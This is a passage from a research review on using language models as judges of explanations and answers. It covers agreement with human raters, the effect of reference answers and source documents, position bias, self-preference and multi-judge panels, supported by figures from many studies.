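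The faithfulness marks depended heavily on the explanation method, which accounted for about 87% of their variation across the five methods. The prompt names the method, so GPT-5.4's marks may reflect the method's reputation. The marks correlated at 0.75 with stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But this correlation may reflect only that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher marks.

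Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found no significant correlation between judges' ratings and people's. They tested whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, makes models worse at explaining their own answers. The explanations came from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at full precision and in three quantized versions. Forty-eight people and three judge models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma3-27B and GPT-OSS-120B) rated them for trustworthiness and coherence from 1 to 5.

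The test could easily miss a moderate correlation. Its p-values are consistent with a comparison of twelve averages, one for each version of the model, and with twelve points a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. On written explanations, the correlation with people's ratings reached 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 on trustworthiness and 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence, so moderate agreement remains possible. The judges did worse on counterfactual examples, in which a model edits the input just enough to change its answer, and their correlations with people were weak or negative.

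The scores are more informative than the correlations. DeepSeek-R1 rated the written explanations of eleven of the twelve versions above 4.7 for trustworthiness on average, while people's averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. The judge's scores were so high that they could barely separate better explanations from worse ones. The judges often gave counterfactual examples lower scores than people did. For instance, people gave the largest model at full precision 4.30 for trustworthiness, while GPT-OSS-120B gave it 1.67.

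Comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed this. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B ranked the twelve versions almost identically for the trustworthiness of written explanations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were too small for the judges to detect, and that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length. Quantization lowered people's ratings by at most 8.5% on average. In ACORN, by contrast, sources' average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 stars. Explanations that differ that much are much easier to rank, so a correlation measured on one set may not hold for another with a narrower range of ratings.

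An earlier experiment used a still weaker test of agreement. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 38 participants with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model as judges of explanations for a program that identifies iris species from four measurements. Each judge saw a flower's measurements with a LIME explanation, an explanation based on similar flowers, or no explanation. The judge then predicted the species and rated five statements, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process."

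The study concludes that the models assess explanations effectively on such statements but are not ready to replace people. Its hypothesis was that the ratings of models and people would not differ significantly. But the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence of agreement, because the sample may be too small to reveal one, and two groups can give the same average rating while disagreeing about every explanation. It is also unclear what a model's rating measures when the model rates how much an explanation helped its own decision. Asking the model to predict the species is a better test, because the prediction is right or wrong regardless of what the judge thinks of the explanation.

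### Other tasks, other raters and newer judges

Agreement varies just as widely on other kinds of text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 data sets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. GPT-4o reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ratings and an average kappa of 0.28 on labels. Its results on individual data sets ranged from close agreement to slightly negative values, which occurred on judgments of conversation safety.

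The items most like explanations are pieces of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's graded ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on school mathematics, and at between 0.49 and 0.57 on three datasets about reading, common sense and the logical relation between sentences. This fits the results on explanations, since it is easier to show that a step in arithmetic is wrong than that a reason in ordinary language is weak.

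Human disagreement cannot explain all the poor results. On labels for one set of conversations, people clearly shared a standard that GPT-4o didn't apply. Single raters reached a kappa of 0.88 with the combined human verdict, while GPT-4o reached only 0.24.

Two other findings suggest caution about the studies of explanations. On graded ratings, all eleven models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts, like models, may rely more on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. Most raters of explanations were members of the public recruited online, so the figures may overstate how well a judge would agree with a specialist. The small study of court cases, which found only fair agreement with a legal expert, is consistent with this. The models also agreed better with people about human writing than about machine-generated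 text, and most explanations that need a judge are machine-generated.

All of these judges are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. ACORN used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and JUDGE-BENCH used models of about the same age. The newest judges compared with people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, were current in the spring of 2026. The housing study used a more recent judge, GPT-6 Luna, but compared its marks with the rules, not with human ratings.

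Newer models probably catch more of the errors that a judge can find by checking the source, because finding them depends on reasoning. It is less clear that newer models agree better with people on matters of taste. In ACORN, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 for GPT-3.5 to 0.72 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o did no better a year later.

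## What can a judge not see without a reference answer?

A judge without a reference has to work out what a correct text would say, so it tends to miss the errors it would make itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well judges mark answers about business and finance, includes a question about how a woman's two-year lease of telephones from 1 April 2023 affects her accounts for 2023. She pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875.

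Suppose another model gives the expense as $3,000 because she had paid only that much by December. A judge that would have made the same mistake will probably accept this answer, however carefully it reads the text. If its prompt includes the correct answer, $7,875, the judge only has to compare the two numbers.

A judge can therefore be good at a subject and still miss many errors. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions wrong. A judge that would make the same mistake on 15 of those, and answer the other 85 questions correctly, would still accept half of the model's wrong answers.

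### Judges grade best what they can answer

Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older set of test questions for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could compare how well each judge graded questions it had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

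GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was as follows:

| Reference in the prompt | Choosing between two answers: questions GPT-4o got right | Questions it got wrong | Marking one answer: questions GPT-4o got right | Questions it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

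Without a reference, GPT-4o was much worse at grading answers to questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Those answers can't have been too hard to grade, because a human-written reference raised its kappa above 0.8. When the smaller model Phi 4 chose between two answers to questions it had failed, a reference raised its score from chance level to 0.75.

GPT-4o's own answer was a useful reference when it was right, but when it was wrong, kappa for choosing between two answers fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because the judge was comparing both with a wrong solution. Not every judge showed this drop, and two of them did slightly better with their own wrong answers as references when they graded one answer at a time.

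A good reference can make up for a much weaker judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade the same answers better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o could without one. With that reference, Qwen also seems to grade better than GPT-4o does with its own answer as the reference. When grading one answer at a time, Qwen reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had got right and 0.56 on questions it had got wrong, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 and 0.13. This comparison is rough because the two models had failed different questions.

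Newer models show the same effect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which are meant to give quick verdicts in place of a full judge. When given a reference answer, 11 of them reached 90 to 93% accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Claude Opus and of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, both much more capable models.

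A model can write the reference if somebody checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had altered to include an error. A reference with a mistake can therefore be worse than none, and such mistakes are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

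GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better and so should be better judges of these questions, but people will also use them to judge harder ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a model's quality. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can cut that number by more than half.

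### Too generous or too strict

Without a reference answer, judges tend to give wrong answers credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in experiments covering three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what each judge knew about the task it had to grade, then varied whether and where the prompt included the reference answer. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings.

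That 85% is the highest figure across the settings, not a typical one. Kranti and Vajjala also compared a subset of the verdicts with human labels and found that the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human labels. They recommend testing a judge with references on a sample of the task before relying on it without references.

Judges also tend to be lenient when they rate texts on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings of single answers bunch near the top, since most answers look good when read alone.

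However, a judge that lacks information can also be far too strict if its task is to find errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in summaries of news articles. Without the article to check against, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained an error, but also 80% of the correct ones.

They also found signs that a judge uses its own beliefs in place of the reference. On a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The question may have prompted the judge to think of its own answer and then reject answers that differed. But the two prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the whole cause.

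### What the source adds

In their main experiments, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who all work at the company Hosho, kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied only the material it saw. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test finds three passages and replies that they don't give enough information to determine the cost. This is false, because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong with the reply in any of three attempts without the passages, but when it was given them, it found the error and cited the price range.

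Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of the source more broadly by having three judges decide whether 1,100 claims were true to a document, then comparing the verdicts with human labels. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unfaithful claims a judge flags and the share of faithful claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the document than the weakest judge did with it.

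This is strong evidence that a judge needs the source to check claims about it. The three judges had similar scores, though, and a better one might still help without the source, since a model with more knowledge could recognise more false claims from memory. But general knowledge wouldn't be enough to check whether a particular family owns a house.

The source also has to match the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the correct source reduced them to 7.5. The judge did almost as well with only part of the source. Given just the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and made 3.73 false complaints per error-free answer instead of 3.36.

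Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand, so their results warrant some caution. The result on the 1,100 claims uses human labels directly, but some others, including those on news summaries, rely on a small language model to determine whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. No person checked these decisions, though a second model checked a sample of them.

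### When a reference misleads

A reference shows one correct text, and a good text may differ from it. The news summaries show how much harm this can do. For each one, Kumar and colleagues also had a summary written by a person, and they tested the judge with and without it:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
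| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error. Providing the article raised it by 0.195, but adding the reference lowered it by 0.160, removing 82% of the gain. Providing the reference alone was no better than providing neither.

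Summaries of the same article can cover different facts. If a summary includes a fact that the reference leaves out, a judge comparing the two may call that fact unsupported even though the article supports it. The judge may have relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding a passage in an article, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this directly. Two repetitions gave similar scores, but both used the same judge and summaries.

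A reference did help where each question had only one correct answer. On 500 pairs of answers to such questions, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the source raised the score by about another 0.05. Part of the reference's benefit is almost automatic, since a correct short answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference, compared with 85% with the source.

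*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports a similar split. The decision models did well with a reference when a task had one correct answer. On tasks that tested whether a text followed precise instructions, one model's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

References can also be incomplete. *LEGAL-UQA* (2024), a set of constitutional questions in Urdu and English, asks when someone may appeal against a judgment. The reference answer omits one route, which is open when a High Court takes over a case from a lower court and imposes a death or life sentence. Two models included this route, and people gave their answers full marks, but an automated judge rejected them. The judge had the passage that showed the answers were correct, but it seems to have followed the reference instead.

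A correct but short reference can cause the same problem. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. When it wrongly rejected an answer, it was usually because the answer gave more specific details than the brief official reference.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

References can still help with open-ended tasks if the judge gets clear instructions. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models choose the better of two responses to an instruction, and compared the models' choices with people's. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and the judges were all weaker models. Across five data sets, average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one.

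Most of this gain depended on the prompt. Two earlier prompts included a reference but gave little guidance on using it, and they improved accuracy by only about 2 points over their reference-free versions. The best prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and consider how the reference fulfils the instruction, then compare each response with it.

On one of the five data sets, which consisted of summaries written to specific instructions, the reference raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. The judge of news summaries had a different task, which may be why that result seems to contradict this one. A good example can help a judge decide which of two summaries is better overall, but it can't show whether a sentence is false, because the facts may be in the article and not in the example. The task may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different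 judges, and Shi and colleagues gave theirs more guidance.

Their best prompt told the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which could be harmful when judging explanations. The instruction makes sense for a chatbot that pads its answers. But if a reference for the housing refusal mentions only the family's assets, a judge following it would penalise an explanation that also mentions the house.

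### References that conflict with what the judge believes

Even a judge with a reference may ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers by the given reference. In one case, the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For each question, each judge marked one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement.

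With the replacement, a judge that follows its reference scores 100%. One that ignores the reference and goes by the true answer scores zero, and one that rejects both answers scores 50%. These are the results for science questions with a randomly chosen replacement:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
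| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the replacement. They could do the task, because their accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. More plausible replacements also lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling from 99.1% to 77.1% on the science questions. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

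Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation has become much smaller, although they call it fundamental to judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in each of the eight comparisons, and Qwen-3-30B lost far less when it used its built-in reasoning. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem could instead grow with stronger models. Its evidence is how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge.

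A judge is sometimes right to ignore the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that a few judges detected a wrong reference and still graded the answer correctly. Ignoring the reference is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's training data is out of date. For example, if the asset limit for public housing rose after the judge was trained, the judge might reject a correct explanation that uses the new figure. Models like GPT-5 would probably follow the reference here, but older or smaller ones might not.

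### What this means for explanations

None of these experiments had judges grade explanations of decisions or predictions, so we can only infer how the results apply to them. That depends largely on how many different explanations would be acceptable. A program failure often has one root cause, and a short description of it can serve as a reference, much as the answer to a factual question does. The human raters in Porbeck and colleagues' study of failure explanations had this kind of reference.

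The housing refusal has two independent reasons, and either one correctly explains it. If a reference gives only one, a judge could mark down an explanation that gives the other. A complete reference would avoid this, but to write it, someone has to check the application against every rule. GPT-6 Luna's results in Arunkumar V's study suggest that a capable judge can do that itself if it has the rules and the application.

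The source may be especially important for judging completeness. Kumar and colleagues separated questions that call for a full list, such as all the reasons for a refusal, from questions that any one correct item would answer. Without the source, the judge found 53% of the errors in answers to the first kind and 71% in answers to the second. Giving it the source raised these rates by 39 and 25 points. The difference between these gains was just short of statistical significance, with only 166 answers.

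For the credit prediction, the SHAP weights and the prediction would help a judge more than a reference explanation, because many different explanations can describe the same weights. Recommendation messages can also take many forms, so data about the titles should help more than a reference message.

A judge given a source or a reference still can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. For example, only one of the two identical apple calculations from earlier is faithful, but both would match a reference solution exactly.

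## Do the order and the authorship of explanations change the verdict?

Suppose a judge has to choose the more complete of two explanations of the housing refusal. One names the family's assets and the other names the home, so neither is more complete. A judge that picks whichever explanation it reads first has *position bias*. A judge that picks the one it wrote may have *self-preference*, meaning it favours its own text more than the quality justifies. A user can easily measure position bias by swapping the order and asking again. Self-preference is much harder to measure, because the judge's own text may be better.

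### The swap test

The usual test for position bias gives the judge each pair twice, the second time in the opposite order. A judge that goes by the content should pick the same explanation both times. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

| Judge's choice over the two orders | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| The same explanation both times | 72 |
| Whichever explanation came first | 20 |
| Whichever explanation came second | 8 |

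The judge's consistency is 72%. In the other 28% of pairs, its verdict flips when the order is swapped, because it picks whichever explanation comes first (20%) or second (8%). Suppose two writers are compared on 100 pairs and the 72 consistent verdicts split evenly between them. If the judge saw each pair only once, a writer would win 36 + 20 = 56 comparisons if their explanations always came first, and 36 + 8 = 44 if they always came second.

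Some studies report only how much a judge favours one position. This judge picks the first explanation in 112 of its 200 judgments (56%), which is 6 percentage points above an even split. If the 28 flips had been 14 in each direction, the judge would have favoured neither position but been just as inconsistent.

### How common is position bias?

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of the pairs, favored whichever answer came first in 30%, and favored the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56%, so part of its inconsistency came from a preference for the name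 "Assistant A".

This was a hard test because both answers came from the same model, and even people could not always tell which was better. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the way these models read text left to right, but they did not test either idea.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2024) collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. They repeated some prompts unchanged to check whether the verdicts that flipped when answers were reordered were just random variation. The most capable judges gave the same verdict on repeated prompts more than 95% of the time, so most of their flips must have come from the order. On MT-Bench, consistency across orders ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the judges had to pick the best of three answers instead of two, GPT-3.5's consistency fell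 from 70% to 34% and GPT-4o's from 76% to 68%.

They also found that verdicts flip more often when two answers are close in quality. This is partly a result of their method. They measured quality by how often the judges themselves picked each model's answers and counted a flip as half a win for each side, so many flips make two models look close even if they aren't. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by using texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them, a task similar to judging the clarity of explanations. It also found position bias mostly on close pairs. The judges' consistency poorly predicted how well their rankings matched the teachers'.

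Newer judges are generally less sensitive to order, but it still affects their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead them. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 12 to 15% for four releases of MiniMax M2. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

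*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench. The lean was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lean of 0.038. These figures don't show how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

The results are worse for text that is meant to sell. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31% of their verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, counting changes between a win and a tie. The rate was 24% even for the best judge. Netflix's recommendation messages are also partly advertising, so a pairwise judge of them could have similar trouble.

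The same model can favor the first answer on one task and the second on another, so a user can't correct the bias by measuring it once and subtracting it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs when the order was swapped, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position even more strongly, choosing it both times in 794 of its 908 inconsistent pairs and the first position both times in only one.

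None of these studies had judges compare explanations of decisions or predictions. But competent writers given the same case will often produce explanations of similar quality, and order matters most for such pairs.

### What swapping repairs

Zheng and colleagues recommend declaring a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders, and otherwise calling a tie. In the example, this gives 72 winners and 28 ties, and neither writer gains from the order. This method takes two judgments per pair. Showing each pair once in a random order takes only one, and the advantage from the order evens out over many pairs, although any single verdict may still depend on it.

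Averaging the judge's probabilities keeps more information than calling a tie. Suppose the judge gives explanation A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 65%, so A wins. If coming first adds 25 points and coming second subtracts 25, averaging removes the order effect exactly. If the effect is larger in one order, some of it remains.

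Swapping can appear to make a judge less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to Shi and colleagues' paper of the same title, found that swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 4 to 13 points. The paper's explanation is that swapping discards correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better. But a verdict that flips is right in only one of the two orders, so a single judgment gets about half of these pairs right by luck. If flips are scored as ties and ties count as errors, a judge that flips on 28% of pairs loses about 14 points. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from no longer counting lucky verdicts as correct.

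Swapping the order of two explanations does not remove a judge's bias toward length or formatting. A judge that always picks the longer explanation passes the swap test. The same paper compared versions of answers with and without markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). Four of the five judges preferred the markdown version in 73 to 97% of pairs, while people preferred it in 57%.

Scoring each explanation separately avoids position bias between explanations, because the judge sees only one at a time. Zheng and colleagues found that when neither GPT-4 nor the human experts called a tie, they agreed 85% of the time, whether GPT-4 scored answers separately or compared them side by side. Separate scoring did produce more ties. The order of the options on the rating scale might still affect a score, so Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) shuffled them in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric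 Judges*.

### Why would a judge prefer its own text?

Separate scoring doesn't remove self-preference, because a judge can overrate its own explanation without seeing another. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the models preferred their own answers.

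Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a way to detect self-preference without human ratings. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with each other's. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, the shares would add up to 130%, so at least one model would have to be overrating its own work. The actual shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

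Panickssery and colleagues suggest that judges prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers swapped the names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, even though the other model had written it. There was no clear effect on the other set, and Llama 2 showed none on either. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

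A rival explanation is that judges like familiar text, whoever wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every token had a probability of 1/20, it is 20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing likely tokens. Compared with people, the judges overrated low-perplexity text regardless of whether they had written it.

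If judges prefer their own text because they recognize it as theirs, telling them who wrote a text should change their scores, and familiar text by another model should not score higher. If they prefer it because it is familiar, naming the author shouldn't change their scores, and self-preference should disappear when the texts are equally familiar.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations, familiarity and recognition, using a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own output. Among the quarter of texts most familiar to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for code, so familiarity can't fully explain the bias there. For health advice it was only 1.03, which leaves little for recognition to explain. For code that the judges identified as their own, the ratio was 1.88. This supports the recognition explanation, but a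 judge might also be more likely to identify code as its own because it rates the code highly.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having judges score selections that models had made. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality, the judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

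A judge may give a text a higher score because it classifies the text as its own, and it may also favour familiar phrasing from any writer. Removing the writer's name from the prompt is an easy precaution against label bias, but it doesn't hide the writing style.

### Bias or better writing?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming, where an answer key or a program can check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answers was mostly justified. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the model chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

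But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Larger models tended to do this more often than smaller ones.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it found that larger models overrate themselves less. It compared judges' scores for their own answers with those of other models that served as neutral judges. Both findings can be true because a strong model has fewer bad answers to defend. Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons for each judge:

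| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own answer is better | 90 | 50 |
| It chooses its own when that is better | 87 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| It chooses its own when that is worse | 8 of 10 | 25 of 50 |
| It chooses its own in total | 95 | 60 |
| Excess over the number it should choose | 5 | 10 |

The strong judge favors its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is worse, compared with 50% for the weak judge, but the strong judge's total excess is half as large.

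Even a judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself, because a judge that got a question wrong will often accept the same mistake from anyone, as Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. When a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

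They reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs. About 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured disappeared. The results still differed a great deal between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
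| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries, which is the opposite of self-preference. But there were only 104 of these summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse. The control is also less exact for summaries than for mathematics, because two summaries can lose to the same rival and still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results overall when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

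Self-preference is therefore much smaller than earlier studies suggested, but it is probably real for some larger models. It is less clear whether reasoning reduces it. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had no consistent benefit and often made Qwen models more biased.

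### Do judges prefer their own explanations?

Explanations rarely have an answer key, so separating a judge's bias from an explanation's merit requires human ratings or labels from other models. Labels from models can add their own biases. Direct evidence on explanations is scarce, and the closest study did not have judges choose between explanations.

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) used two data sets. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In HealthFC, it decides whether medical evidence supports a health claim. Four models wrote explanations for 840 e-SNLI examples and 750 HealthFC examples, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The researchers then gave these explanations to other models and measured how often those models answered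 correctly.

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that models do not consistently perform best with their own explanations. Among the model-written explanations, both GPT-4o mini and Llama did best with GPT-4o mini's on e-SNLI and with Llama's on HealthFC.

This shows that a model isn't necessarily helped most by its own explanations, but it could be helped more by another model's explanation and still give its own a higher score. The Llama that answered the questions was also a newer version than the one that wrote the explanations. The researchers evaluated the explanations with G-Eval, and GPT-4o mini's scored highest on both data sets, but the differences were small. On e-SNLI, the four models' average scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.176 when their prompts contained no examples. Detecting self-preference from such scores would require several judges to score the same explanations.

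Lukassen and colleagues had two judges score their forecast explanations but averaged the scores. If DeepSeek-R1 also came first on GPT-4's scores alone, self-preference could not be the only reason for its lead.

### Judges from other model families

The simplest precaution is to use a judge model from a different company than the writer, especially if the writer will revise its explanations using the judge's feedback. This prevents the judge from recognising its own text, but it may not remove a preference for familiar text, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same material.

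A user can also average the scores of several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. If one of three judges adds 0.6 points to its own explanations, the average rises by only 0.2. Leaving that judge out when it wrote the explanation removes the bonus, although the remaining judges may still share other biases.

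Panels can also correct ordinary mistakes, but only if their members make different ones. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but only 80% of the time if they always make the same errors.

Actual judges are often much closer to the second case. Yang and colleagues asked the same model several times and estimated how strongly its errors were correlated, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models on LLMBar, and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models. By their formula, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the majority accuracy of the three judges in the example to 80.5%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

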